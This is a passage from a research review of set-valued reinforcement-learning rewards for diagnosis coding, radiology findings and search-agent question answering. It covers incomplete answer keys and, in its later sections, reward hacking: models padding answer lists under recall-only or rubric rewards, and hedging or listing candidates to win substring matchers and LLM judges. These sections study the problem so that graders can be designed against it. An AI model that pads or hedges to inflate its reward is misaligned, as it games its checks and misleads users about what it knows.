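The penalty for long responses discourages long reasoning but has little effect on the number of diagnoses. It starts at 500 tokens and deducts about 0.00015 for each further token, so a ten-token diagnosis deducts about 0.0015, whereas a right or wrong answer usually changes the F1 by several hundredths. Zou and colleagues control the list later, by generating three lists of secondary diagnoses and keeping the diagnoses that appear in at least two.

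### Findings in radiology reports

Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification*, trained small models to list which of 13 findings, if any, a chest X-ray report mentions. They first used supervised fine-tuning on 2,000 reports labelled by GPT-4o, then GRPO on the same reports with a reward for accurate classification and correct format.

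On 1,000 further reports, GRPO raised the recall of Qwen2.5-3B from 53.9% to 64.8% and lowered its precision only slightly, from 78.7% to 77.8%. Its lists grew from 68 to 83 answers for every 100 in the answer key, and about three-quarters of the extra answers were right. Phi-3 also gave longer lists, and its F1 rose from 60.8% to 65.8%. Llama 3.1-8B gave more answers than the key contained even before training, and its F1 fell from 80.9% to 80.4%.

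GPT-4o also labelled these 1,000 reports. Wei and colleagues think this explains why GRPO's advantage was smaller there than on reports labelled by radiologists, since a model that has learned GPT-4o's mistakes is not penalised for them when scored against GPT-4o's labels. GRPO improved the pooled F1 in eight of the nine combinations of model and radiologist-labelled test set, but those sets are small, with 100, 50 and 50 reports.

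GRPO also restored part of the Llama model's ability to explain its answers, after supervised fine-tuning on bare lists had taught it to write only the list. Two radiologists compared the two models' explanations for 50 reports without knowing which model had written them. One preferred the GRPO model's explanation in 30 cases and the supervised model's in 17. The other preferred the GRPO model's in 18 and the supervised model's in 11, and had no preference in the rest.

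### A Jaccard reward for diagnosis

*MedTVT-R1* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to make a diagnosis from an electrocardiogram, a chest X-ray and a blood test. The model answers with a set drawn from seven common diseases and their subtypes, such as pneumonia, diabetes and atrial fibrillation. The 8,331 training cases and 375 test cases all come from the Boston hospital that supplied the MIMIC records.

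The language model, LLaMA 3.2-1B, was trained in three stages. It first learned to describe each kind of data separately. It then learned to combine them into a diagnosis through supervised fine-tuning on explanations that GPT-4o had written after being told the correct diseases. Finally, it was trained for 500 steps with GRPO on the sum of two rewards, one for the correct format and one equal to the Jaccard score of the disease set.

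| Version | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the first stage | 0.498 | 0.521 | 0.467 |
| Without GRPO | 0.524 | 0.578 | 0.499 |
| All three stages | 0.541 | 0.591 | 0.519 |

GRPO raised F1 by 2 points, and both precision and recall rose. Zhang and colleagues give no error range, and with 375 patients some of that gain may be due to chance. Leaving out the first stage, which is unrelated to the reward, lowered F1 by 5 points.

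The version without GRPO lacks the whole third stage, including the format reward and 500 steps of further training, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the Jaccard reward. No version used GRPO with F1 or exact match, so the results do not show whether Jaccard was a good choice.

List length is harder to work out here. The reported F1 of 0.519 is below the harmonic mean of the reported precision and recall, which is 0.565. The scores are probably averages over patients or diseases, in which case dividing recall by precision does not give the number of answers per key entry.

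The reward program gives 0 when both the answer set and the key are empty. If the training data include any patients with none of the seven diseases, training would therefore not teach the model to leave them without a diagnosis.

The answer keys come from the diagnoses recorded at the end of the emergency or hospital stay, but the model sees tests from the first three days. Some diagnoses in a key may therefore rest on facts found later. Those diagnoses are uncertain given what the model sees, but the key counts them all as correct.

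### Partial credit for nearly correct codes

F1 and Jaccard penalize a near miss as much as a wild guess. *DeepICD-R1* (Röhr, Steffek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes them using the hierarchy of ICD-10, which groups full codes into categories and categories into broad chapters. Its reward gives partial credit according to how much of the path from chapter to full code is right. If the recorded code is N17.9 (unspecified acute kidney failure), N17.0 (kidney failure with tubular necrosis) shares its category, N18.9 (unspecified chronic kidney disease) shares only its chapter, and J18.9 (pneumonia) shares neither.

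This is more reliable than word-level F1, because synonyms such as "acute kidney failure" and "acute renal failure" lead to the same code.

The main version of DeepICD-R1, however, predicts a single diagnosis from a patient's hospital admission note, so it is not a set-valued method. The model card for *DeepICD-R1-7B*, from the research group DATEXIS, which developed the model, confirms this. Röhr and colleagues report consistent gains in accuracy from combining GRPO with supervised training on more than 90,000 written examples of reasoning. The card for a related model, *DeepICD-R1-Llama-8B*, lists the best macro-F1 as 59.5% for chapters, 15.6% for categories and 4.3% for full codes. The card is a second-hand summary of the paper, but if the figures are right, the model usually finds the right area of medicine and seldom the exact code.

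The code repository, DATEXIS's *DeepICD-R1*, also describes a version that predicts several codes, with separate reasoning for each. Its default reward adds 15 for each exact match and deducts 0.2 for each code that does not match and 0.0001 for each character of the response. The published results may have used a different reward, but this one shows that a penalty can be too small to have much effect.

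The reward for one match offsets the penalties for 75 wrong codes. Without the length penalty, a further code would be worth giving at any probability above 0.2/15.2, or 1.3%. Writing 500 characters of reasoning for the code adds a length penalty of 0.05 and raises the threshold to 1.6%. Under F1, the threshold for Qwen3-4B on the full MIMIC-III task is 28%. The multi-code reward is therefore close to a pure coverage reward, and a model that learned to maximise it would list nearly every plausible code. The 1,024-token limit on responses would shorten the lists more than either penalty.

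### Sets of answers in science and law

None of these training experiments used scientific or legal questions. The formulas still predict some problems a developer would face in those fields, though only training could show how much they matter.

Biologists describe what a protein does with terms from the Gene Ontology, a shared vocabulary in which specific terms sit below broader ones. A protein with protein kinase activity also has kinase activity, transferase activity and catalytic activity. If the answer key lists all four terms, plain matching gives an F1 of 0.40 to a model that answers only "catalytic activity" and to one that answers only "protein kinase activity", although the specific answer implies the other three terms and the broad one gives very little information.

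A grader can fix this by adding the broader terms to the model's answer before computing F1. "Protein kinase activity" then scores 1, and "catalytic activity" still scores 0.40. A wrong but related answer, "lipid kinase activity", scores 0.75 because its three broader terms are all correct. This gives the same kind of partial credit as the hierarchical reward in DeepICD-R1, but uses ordinary F1.

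A chemistry question may have too many acceptable answers to list conveniently. For example, 75 structures have the formula C₁₀H₂₂, not counting mirror-image forms. If the task is to name one molecule with that formula, a correct answer earns only 0.03 under F1 against a key of all 75. It makes more sense to treat this as an any-one question and have a program check whether the proposed molecule fits the formula. Some of the tasks for ether0, a chemistry model from 2025, use a checker that accepts any valid molecule. Because these tasks have no answer key, the checker can measure precision but not recall.

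Such a reward does not encourage variety, since a model that names the straight-chain molecule, decane, every time gets the maximum reward. If a chemist wants several candidates, the fixed-length reward of Puri and colleagues would suit the task better, because it can count how many of K distinct molecules pass the check.

Legal questions often have answers that exclude one another. Suppose a defendant certainly committed burglary and caused one death, which the court is equally likely to treat as murder or manslaughter. The answer key will be either burglary and murder or burglary and manslaughter.

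| Answer set | Expected exact match | Expected F1 | Expected Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary, murder | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Burglary, murder, manslaughter | 0 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Burglary | 0 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

Expected F1 is highest for the answer listing all three offences unless one of the two versions has a probability above 0.6, although a court would not normally convict someone of both murder and manslaughter for the same death. Expected Jaccard is equal for the three-offence answer and an answer listing only one version's offences when each version has a probability of 0.5. If either version is more likely, Jaccard is higher for that version alone. Under exact match, the more likely version alone always has a higher expected reward than the three-offence answer.

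Whether the long answer is a fault depends on why the question is asked. A lawyer who asks which charges a client might face wants all three offences. Someone who asks how the court will rule wants one complete outcome, so a grader should compare complete outcomes, as the Japanese medical keys do by listing alternative pairs. Multi-select items on law exams are already graded this way when they require an exact match, but an exact-match training reward gives no credit for getting the burglary right if another offence is wrong.

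### What the gains over supervised fine-tuning show

The gains from GRPO vary widely with the length of the lists that supervised fine-tuning produced. The table covers Wang and colleagues' eight settings and the three models that Wei and colleagues tested on 1,000 reports, and orders them by list length. List length is the number of answers per 100 key entries, and F1 is pooled.

| Model and task | Length before GRPO | Length after GRPO | F1 before | Change in F1 |
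|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MIMIC-III, all codes | 66 | 89 | 36.3 | +12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, radiology | 68 | 83 | 64.0 | +6.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MIMIC-III, all codes | 71 | 82 | 45.8 | +10.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MIMIC-IV, all codes | 80 | 85 | 52.0 | +6.6 |
| Phi-3, radiology | 80 | 87 | 60.8 | +5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MIMIC-IV, all codes | 103 | 84 | 49.5 | +3.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, MIMIC-IV, 50 codes | 104 | 94 | 73.0 | +0.6 |
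| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MIMIC-IV, 50 codes | 107 | 96 | 71.9 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, MIMIC-III, 50 codes | 107 | 95 | 72.6 | +1.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, radiology | 109 | 109 | 80.9 | −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MIMIC-III, 50 codes | 113 | 97 | 69.4 | +1.3 |

Every model whose lists were clearly too short gained at least 5 points. Models whose lists were already at least as long as the key gained less than 4 points, and usually about 1. GRPO may therefore help partly by teaching a model when to stop listing answers. But the models with short lists also tended to have low F1 scores, so they may have gained more because they had more room to improve. The result for Qwen2.5-1.5B on all MIMIC-IV codes slightly favors the first explanation, because that model started with a low F1 but long lists and gained less than the other models that coded the full set.

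If the gain comes mostly from learning when to stop, a method that needs less compute may achieve the same result. A developer could sample several lists from the supervised model, count how often each code appears and keep those above a cut-off chosen on held-out data, as Wang and colleagues did to set the threshold for PLM-ICD. Zou and colleagues keep diagnoses that appear in two of three lists, and Wei and colleagues take a majority vote over several outputs. Wei and colleagues applied the same vote to the supervised models, so their comparison is fair in that respect, but a majority vote fixes the cut-off at one half. Under the half-F1 rule it should be lower, at about 0.32 for an F1 of 64%. None of the studies compared GRPO with a supervised model with a cut-off tuned this way.

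The larger uncertainty is whether the reward or the additional training produced the gains. In the study by Wang and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning took about 24 hours, while GRPO took about 120 hours on the 50 most common codes and 160 on the full set. They do not report results for a model given that extra time in supervised training instead. This comparison would be useful because *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), which studies the related task of assigning one billing group to each hospital stay, found that the results of reinforcement learning depended on how many examples the model had seen in supervised fine-tuning. It also found that scaling up the supervised stage may be more effective than scaling up reinforcement learning alone.

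The radiology study comes closest to this control. Wei and colleagues gave one version of each model a second round of supervised training, on 200 reports with written reasoning, instead of GRPO. The GRPO version generally classified findings better, by a margin that varied between test sets, and the supervised version wrote better explanations. But the second supervised round used different data and a tenth as many reports as GRPO, so this comparison does not match the amount of training either.

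The choice between set-valued rewards is even less settled. Wang and colleagues used only F1 and Zhang and colleagues only Jaccard, on different tasks and with different models, so comparing their gains of 10.7 and 2.0 points would not show which reward is better. Neither study ran GRPO with an exact-match reward, which would show whether partial credit helps at all. Wang, Wei, Zhang and Röhr and their colleagues also all trained on records from the same Boston hospital, so their results are not fully independent.

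To separate these effects, researchers could start several runs from the same supervised model and give them equal computing time. One run would continue supervised training, and the others would use GRPO with exact match, F1, Jaccard and F-beta rewards. Each run would need to be repeated with several random seeds, since some of the reported differences are smaller than a point. The researchers would also have to report the average number of answers along with precision and recall. Otherwise, a reward that only changed the length of the lists could be mistaken for one that improved the model's medical knowledge.

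## Correct answers that the answer key leaves out

F1 penalises correct answers that the key leaves out, as in the earlier case of a discharge summary with only one recorded code. Suppose A, B, C and D are all correct answers to a question, but the key lists only A and B.

| Answer set | F1 against the key {A, B} | F1 against all four correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| {A} | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| {A, B} | 1 | 0.67 |
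| {A, B, C} | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| {A, B, C, D} | 0.67 | 1 |
| {C, D} | 0 | 0.67 |

With the short key, which omits some correct answers, the complete list of correct answers scores no better than A alone. If half the responses in a GRPO group give {A, B} and half give the complete list, the short key results in an advantage of +1 for {A, B} and −1 for the complete list, while a complete key would reverse these advantages.

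Missing key entries also mean that an answer must be more likely to be correct before it is worth giving. By the half-F1 rule, a model with pooled precision and recall of 70% against complete keys should add any answer with more than a 35% chance of being correct. Deleting half of the key entries at random removes about half of the hits and lowers pooled F1 to 47%. A further answer now needs a 23% chance of being in the key. Since only half of the correct answers are still in the key, it needs a 47% chance of being correct, and the model learns to drop answers with a 35% to 47% chance.

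Gaps in real answer keys are unlikely to be random, because someone who records only one answer will tend to record the best-known one. A model trained with such a key could learn to consistently leave out less familiar answers.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models to add and subtract decimals with a grader that rejected correct answers written with a common formatting marker. The models learned to write the same numbers without the marker and ended up about as accurate as with a faultless grader, though it took longer. Rewording doesn't help when the key omits a correct diagnosis, and the model can avoid the penalty only by leaving that diagnosis out. The problem is smaller for questions that ask for any one acceptable answer, because a model that drops an unlisted answer can still give a listed one.

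### How A²Search finds missing answers

Most question-answering datasets record one answer per question. Zhang, Niu and colleagues built an automatic pipeline to find other correct answers in *A²Search* (2025), which they presented at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026. They started with 49,938 training questions: 19,938 from MuSiQue, 15,000 from 2Wiki and 15,000 from Natural Questions. MuSiQue and 2Wiki questions require facts from several Wikipedia pages, while those in Natural Questions are simpler.

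1. **Sampling.** Five existing models that can search Wikipedia each answered every question 16 times. This produced about 3.99 million *trajectories*, which are records of a model's reasoning, searches and final answer.
2. **Filtering.** A language model removed answers that meant the same as the recorded one. If a search model never reached the recorded answer in its 16 attempts, the researchers discarded all of them, on the view that the question was too hard for it. They also removed identical answers, which left 208,829 trajectories.
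3. **Verification.** Four other language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3 and o4-mini) judged whether the search results in each trajectory supported its answer. An answer needed a verdict of "supported" from at least three of them.
4. **Grouping.** Claude 3.7 Sonnet merged answers with the same meaning, such as "five" and "5". One wording became the key entry and the others became its aliases.

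The pipeline found alternative answers for 19.0% of the questions. The share was 27.6% in MuSiQue, 19.3% in Natural Questions and 7.2% in 2Wiki. One MuSiQue question asks who owns the record label of the performer of "What Kind of Love". The performer, Rodney Crowell, has released music on labels belonging to Warner and to Sony, but the dataset lists only Warner as the answer.

Two of the paper's co-authors checked 100 accepted answers at each threshold to choose the number of votes. The last column of the table is an estimate, calculated by multiplying the two columns before it.

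| Votes required | Trajectories kept | Share the checkers judged valid | Estimated valid trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56,986 | 64% | 36,500 |
| 2 | 36,096 | 79% | 28,500 |
| 3 | 19,529 | 96% | 18,700 |
| 4 | 9,655 | 99% | 9,600 |

Requiring three votes keeps most wrong answers out of the keys, but it also discards about half of the valid trajectories that received at least one vote. Some of the discarded trajectories repeat an answer in other words, so fewer entries are missing than trajectories were discarded, but the new keys are probably still incomplete.

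The filtering rule causes another kind of gap because it discarded the 27.4% of model-question pairs in which no attempt matched the recorded answer. If the recorded answer is obscure or wrong and a model always finds a better one, the rule discards the evidence. The pipeline can therefore add entries to a key but is poorly suited to finding wrong keys.

### A reward with a high floor for any hit

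Zhang and colleagues used the extended keys to train Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, using GRPO with 16 responses per question. The reward has three levels:

- 0 if the response has the wrong format
- 0.1 if the format is right but there are no hits
- 1 − α(1 − F1) if there is at least one hit

With α set to 0.4, a single correct answer earns at least 0.6 however many wrong answers come with it, and F1 affects only the remaining 0.4. The table gives the expected reward for the patient who has one of four diseases, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

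| Answers given | Plain F1 | α = 0.8 | α = 0.4 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| 2 | **0.47** | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.45 | **0.55** | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.52 | **0.76** | **0.88** |

Plain F1 is highest for two answers, but at the paper's setting of α the full list is best. Adding a second answer lowers the reward from 1 to 0.87 when the first answer is correct, and raises it from 0.1 to 0.87 when the second is correct. So the second answer is worth giving if it is more than 0.13/0.77, or about 17%, as likely to be correct as the first. Under plain F1, it must be more than half as likely. A model should stop at one answer only if it is at least 85% sure.

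The problem is the jump to 0.6, since the 0.1 for a well-formed wrong answer does little harm. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes an earlier reward that also gives 0.1 when the format is right and nothing matches, but otherwise gives the ordinary word-level F1. If this rule were applied to whole answers, the best list for the patient would still have two diseases.

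### How many answers the trained model gives

Zhang and colleagues trained the 7B model with three values of α. The number of answers rose quickly at 0.2, settled at a moderate level at 0.4, and stayed close to one at 0.8. Higher values of α gave fewer answers, as the calculation predicts, but the number of answers did not match, since the patient example favours three at α = 0.8. The researchers point out that most training questions have only one answer in the key. A model that is usually sure of its answer has less reason to add another than a doctor choosing between four diseases.

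With α at 0.4, the final 7B model gave one answer to 75.1% of the test questions, two to 15.4%, three to 5.1% and more than three to 4.4%. It averaged 1.51 answers per question, and the 3B model averaged 1.23. Most of the 7B model's lists were short even though the reward makes long ones worthwhile when the model is uncertain, probably in part because the prompt asks for at most three different answers.

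GRPO's division by the standard deviation may also have weakened the effect of the floor, because in a group with only two kinds of response, it makes the advantages the same whatever the size of the reward gap. The floor does change the advantages in more varied groups. In the earlier group of eight, where three responses named only A, three named A and B, and two named only D, the floor raises the average advantage of the responses naming A and B from +0.37 to +0.48 and lowers that of the responses naming only A from +0.10 to +0.01.

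A few responses, however, were very long. On MuSiQue the 7B model averaged 2.26 answers per response, although only 6.9% of its responses had more than three, so those must have averaged about eleven. Some of these questions may have many valid answers, but lists this long break the limit in the prompt and are what the reward would lead a very unsure model to produce.

### Precision and recall after training

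The most useful comparison is with SinSearch, a model that Zhang and colleagues trained on the same questions with the original one-answer keys. The test keys for four multi-step benchmarks also list one answer per question, and SinSearch gives one answer, so its precision, recall and F1 are equal. The two precision columns are estimates, in percent, from the recall, F1 and answer counts that Zhang and colleagues report for the 7B version of A²Search.

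| Benchmark | SinSearch, all three scores | A²Search F1 | A²Search recall | Precision, averaged over questions | Precision, pooled over answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 45.6 | 49.5 | 52.1 | 48–50 | 34 |
| 2Wiki | 57.6 | 62.3 | 64.4 | 61–62 | 48 |
| MuSiQue | 25.4 | 30.1 | 34.8 | 28–30 | 15 |
| Bamboogle | 48.8 | 51.7 | 53.6 | 51–52 | 41 |
| Mean | 44.4 | 48.4 | 51.2 | 47–48 | 35 |

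Recall rose by about 7 points and per-question precision by about 3. Pooled precision is much lower because a few lists are very long. On MuSiQue, about 85% of the model's answers did not match the key.

Some answers that the benchmarks count as wrong are correct, because the test keys also leave out valid answers. Zhang and colleagues ran their pipeline on the test questions and found valid alternative answers for 19.7% of those in MuSiQue and 11.1% of those in HotpotQA.

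The paper's main claim is that A²Search's 7B model, with a mean F1 of 48.4%, beats the much larger ReSearch-32B, with 46.2%. That comparison uses one response per question from each model. With three responses per question, ReSearch-32B reached an F1 of 48.8% and a recall of 54.9%, but used more computing power. Repeated responses are also scored more generously. If two of three responses give the same correct answer and the third is wrong, precision is two-thirds and F1 is 0.80. A²Search would get an F1 of 0.67 for a list with one correct and one wrong answer.

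AmbigQA is a fairer test of answer sets because it has the fullest answer keys, with an average of 2.1 answers per question recorded by human annotators. On this benchmark, the 7B model had an F1 of 48.1% and a recall of 43.2%, compared with 44.6% and 38.4% for SinSearch. Its lists were still too short, with an average of 1.45 answers per question, about 69% of the number in the keys.

These results do not show how much of the gain came from the extended keys. SinSearch's prompt also asked for only one answer, so the two models differed in how many answers they could give as well as in their keys. Training a model with the longer prompt, the same reward and the original keys would separate the two effects, but Zhang and colleagues did not do this. They did train a model on 10,036 AmbigQA questions with human-written alternatives, and its mean F1 on the four multi-step benchmarks was 31.1%,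 well below SinSearch. Fuller keys therefore did not help when the training questions were too simple.

### Synonyms and aliases

A key can also leave out a correct wording of an answer it includes. Suppose the key for the discharge summary lists acidosis, hypertension and acute kidney failure, and the grader compares strings. If a model lists all three conditions but writes "high blood pressure" for hypertension, the grader counts one wrong answer and one missing answer, giving an F1 of 0.67. Leaving the condition out would raise the F1 to 0.80, and writing both wordings would raise it to 0.86. The grader rewards the model more for omitting a correct diagnosis or giving it twice than for giving it once in different words.

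In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how often this kind of matching fails in mathematics. Of 226,000 responses that a widely used rule-based grader had marked wrong, two language models both judged 38.5% to be correct. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the key. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), a grader rejected 0.028672 because the key had the equal fraction 448/15625.

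Such errors also waste training data. At one point early in a training run by Xu and colleagues, the rule-based grader found no correct response for 50% of the questions, while the language models found none for 35%. The 15-point difference consists of questions whose responses earned no reward, and so gave no training signal, even though at least one was correct.

The problem is probably worse outside mathematics. Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and report that rule-based graders accept 86% to 93% of correct answers to mathematics questions but only 35% to 58% of correct answers to general-science questions.

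Aliases solve the problem only if the grader treats all aliases of an answer as one entry. Otherwise, a model gets a higher reward for writing two wordings of the same answer. A²Search counts one hit per group of aliases, so a response consisting of two synonyms for one entry has a precision of 50%.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this stops the model from increasing its reward by listing synonyms during training. With α at 0.4, though, a second synonym lowers the reward by only 0.13, whereas a missed match lowers it by 0.9. If the alias list may be incomplete, an extra wording is worth adding whenever it is more than 17% as likely to match as the first, the same threshold as for a different answer.

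The researchers used a language model to rescore every model's answers by meaning, to test whether such variants explained their benchmark results. A²Search's lead over SinSearch on the multi-step benchmarks grew from 4.0 points to 5.2, so its advantage does not seem to come from listing different wordings. For training, Xu and colleagues propose a fix that takes less compute, in which a small language model rechecks only the answers that the rule-based grader rejects. This method raised scores on a benchmark of hard-to-check mathematics answers by up to 10%, though a language-model grader can also accept wrong answers.

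### Answers at different levels of detail

Some of the alternatives that A²Search found are the same answer at a different level of detail. One question asks where the husband of Hayranidil Kadın, an Ottoman consort, died. The recorded answer is Constantinople, and the pipeline added Çırağan Palace, which is in Constantinople. If the key contains both and answers are scored by F1, "Çırağan Palace" alone scores 0.67, even though it implies Constantinople. A model has to list both to get full marks, although the question has only one true answer.

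Published rules for grading these cases differ. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, has an example question that asks for a software version in three parts. The key is 1.5.0, and the grading instructions mark 1.5 as incorrect because it is incomplete. The instructions in *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) allow an answer to omit what the question already implies, so "1.75" needs no unit when the question asks for metres. They also require a number to be correct to the last significant figure in the key, so the tolerance depends on how the key was rounded.

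A grader using a set reward could match a specific answer to any broader entry that it implies, as with the Gene Ontology terms discussed earlier. This requires a list of which terms contain which others. Such lists exist for diagnosis codes but not for most open-ended questions.

### Leaving doubtful answers out of the score

A developer who cannot complete an answer key can still avoid penalising answers that may be correct. *QUEST-LOFT* is a dataset of questions with several answers, and *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT* (2025) describes a manual check of its key. Some of the language models' apparent mistakes were correct answers missing from the key, and some answers in the key had weak evidence. The researchers labelled every candidate answer "match", "no match" or "debatable", and removed the debatable ones from both the key and the models' answers before scoring.

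*EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), a test of searching company documents, applies a similar rule automatically. When a system retrieves a document that is not in the answer key, language models judge whether it is relevant, and only irrelevant documents count as invalid extras.

In the example with the key {A, B}, a grader that removed C and D as debatable would give the complete list an F1 of 1, the same as {A, B}. GRPO would then no longer push the model toward the shorter list, but it would not reward the model for finding C and D either. The model could also add other answers without lowering its score, as long as the judge called them debatable.

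## Graders that give too much credit to broad answer sets

A judge that calls too many answers debatable is one example of a grader that encourages padding, which means adding unlikely answers to a set because the reward pays for them. Suppose the answer key for the patient who coughs up blood contains only tuberculosis. A grader can give a broad response too much credit in several ways:

| What the grader does | Response that gets too much credit | Kind of evidence |
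|---|---|---|
| Counts hits and ignores wrong answers | Tuberculosis, pneumonia, bronchitis, lung cancer | Training runs |
| Searches the text for the right answer | "Pneumonia, not tuberculosis" | Training runs, mostly without figures |
| Judges the whole response and accepts it because the right answer is somewhere in it | "Pneumonia or bronchitis, though tuberculosis is possible" | Evaluation only |
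| Judges each answer separately but accepts near misses | Infection with a related bacterium | Training runs with checklists, not with answer sets |
| Accepts a broad answer in place of a specific one | "A chest infection" | Evaluation, and one training method meant to prevent it |

### Rewards that count only hits

A coverage reward inherently encourages models to pad their answers. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in training in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*. They used a task where a program can compute the correct answer set exactly. In this task, an access rule decides whether an AI agent may carry out an action, based on ten features such as the user's role and the tool requested. The model explains each decision by citing the features that mattered, and these form its answer set. The exact reward is an F1 score for the cited features, with small deductions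 for long responses and for stating the wrong decision.

The researchers trained the same four-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with different rewards and also scored every response with the exact reward. One alternative rewarded only recall. Another rewarded *sufficiency*, meaning that the cited features are enough to determine the decision. A sufficient answer stays sufficient however many irrelevant features the model adds. Before training, the model's exact score was 0.731.

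| Reward used in training | Features cited, start to end | Final score under that reward | Final exact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, first run | 5.3 to 3.9 | 0.838 | 0.838 |
| Exact, second run | 4.0 to 3.8 | 0.905 | 0.905 |
| Recall only | 6.1 to 7.4 | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Sufficiency | 6.0 to 7.5 | 0.940 | 0.667 |

When the model was trained with recall as the only reward, its reward was nearly perfect, but its explanations were slightly worse than before training. Its responses also shortened from about 70 words to 60, so a length limit would not have prevented the padding.

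Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different training software. The recall-only model again cited more features and ended 0.122 below the model trained on the exact reward, a gap of more than four standard errors. The sufficiency reward did harm in all ten repeat runs, but the harm was smaller, at 0.02 to 0.10 compared with 0.22 in the original experiment. The evidence that the sufficiency reward does harm is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much.

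A checklist can act like a coverage reward even when the judge applies it correctly. In *rubric-based* training, a judge marks a response against a list of weighted criteria, such as "mentions that the patient needs a chest X-ray". Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on medical and science questions. In a sample of 500 prompts, 90.2% of the rubric weight was on criteria that require the response to contain something, and only 8.6% on criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content.

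Mahmoud and colleagues compared a model's medical answers before and after training with the more accurate of their two training judges. Three frontier models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, and the original model's on 78.4% when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The answers became longer and made more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. The researchers ran each setting only once and describe the link between the rubric's weights and these changes as a correlation.

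### Substring matching and answer length

Substring matching gives full credit to any text that contains the recorded answer. For the key "tuberculosis", it compares with the stricter string rules as follows:

| Response | Exact match | Word-level F1 | Substring |
|---|---|---|---|
| tuberculosis | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tuberculosis or pneumonia | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| tuberculosis, pneumonia, bronchitis or lung cancer | 0 | 0.29 | 1 |
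| not tuberculosis | 0 | 0.67 | 1 |

Developers of search agents, which look up documents before answering, have seen this effect in training. *R1-Searcher* (2025) reports that a substring reward often produced long responses that included the correct answer among irrelevant information. *ZeroSearch* (2025) describes a model that wrote excessively long answers to raise its chance of including the right one, so its developers switched to word-level F1. They call the original reward exact match, but a strict exact match would have given those answers no credit, so the behaviour fits substring matching better. Neither paper quantifies how much longer the answers became. Substring rewards are also used outside search. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025), which applies RLVR in a range of subjects, includes a baseline reward that checks whether the answer contains the recorded label.

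Word-level F1 still gives a model some reason to write more. By the same argument as the half-F1 rule, an extra word is worth adding if its chance of being in the recorded answer exceeds about half the current score. Under exact match, adding a word to a correct answer reduces its score to zero.

*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (2026) compared word-level F1 and exact match as training rewards on Qwen2.5-7B. During the first 250 training steps, the average answer length was 2.85 with F1 and 2.42 with exact match. The model trained on exact match also scored better on both metrics afterwards. *R1-Searcher*, however, found that word-level F1 gave better final results than exact match, by up to 52.6% on average, and exact match also did worse in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*.

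These results are weak evidence about answer sets, because the answers were only a few words long and the extra length under F1 may be a middle name or an article rather than a second candidate.

### Judges that grade the whole response

A language-model judge can tell "tuberculosis" from "not tuberculosis", but how it grades hedged answers depends on its instructions. *SealQA* (2025), a test of models that search the web, uses grading instructions that permit hedging and guessing under certain conditions. Their examples of correct answers include "most people would say Malia and Sasha, but I'm not sure", which expresses doubt but names no wrong candidate. A list that includes the right answer among several others is harder to grade.

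Other graders have rules for such lists. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) counts "Brazil and Italy" as a failure when the question is who won the 1994 World Cup. A prompt in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) tells the judge to first decide whether the response commits to one answer, offers several candidates without choosing, or gives no real answer. The judge then compares the response with the key.

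In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) tested whether hedging raises the score a judge gives. They removed the options from multiple-choice questions in two benchmarks, which left 3,565 questions, and had two models answer them in free text. One prompt told the models to be vague and include several answers when unsure. Four models, including the two that had answered the questions, then compared the responses with the recorded answers.

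Hedging usually lowered the scores. On the harder benchmark, GPQA Diamond, it changed the mark from "incorrect" to "correct" on at most 9.4% of questions when the judge had to choose between the two. When the judge could give partial credit, hedging raised the score on between 13% and 49% of questions, counting even the smallest increases. Gemma-2-2B, the smallest judge, was the exception and sometimes gave hedged answers higher scores than plain ones.

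This is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. In the one example the paper prints, the plain answer correctly says that certain wavelengths are shorter by a factor of nine. The hedged answer says only that they are shorter by a factor "related to the square of the atomic number", which leaves out the result. Rejecting that answer doesn't show that a judge would reject a list containing the right one. Khatore and colleagues also used fixed prompts, whereas a model in training can adapt its wording to whatever the judge accepts.

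DeepSearchQA tests finished models on 900 research questions, many of which ask for a full list, and its judge compares each answer with the key separately. Depending on the model, 1.9% to 11.7% of responses contained every correct answer and at least one wrong one. Weak models have low rates partly because they seldom find every correct answer. Among the responses that did, 10% to 21% also included wrong answers, and this share was not consistently higher or lower for stronger models. Gupta and colleagues interpret these extra answers as hedging. The models were not trained on the benchmark, so these rates don't measure the effect of a reward.

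### When padding pays under an item-by-item judge

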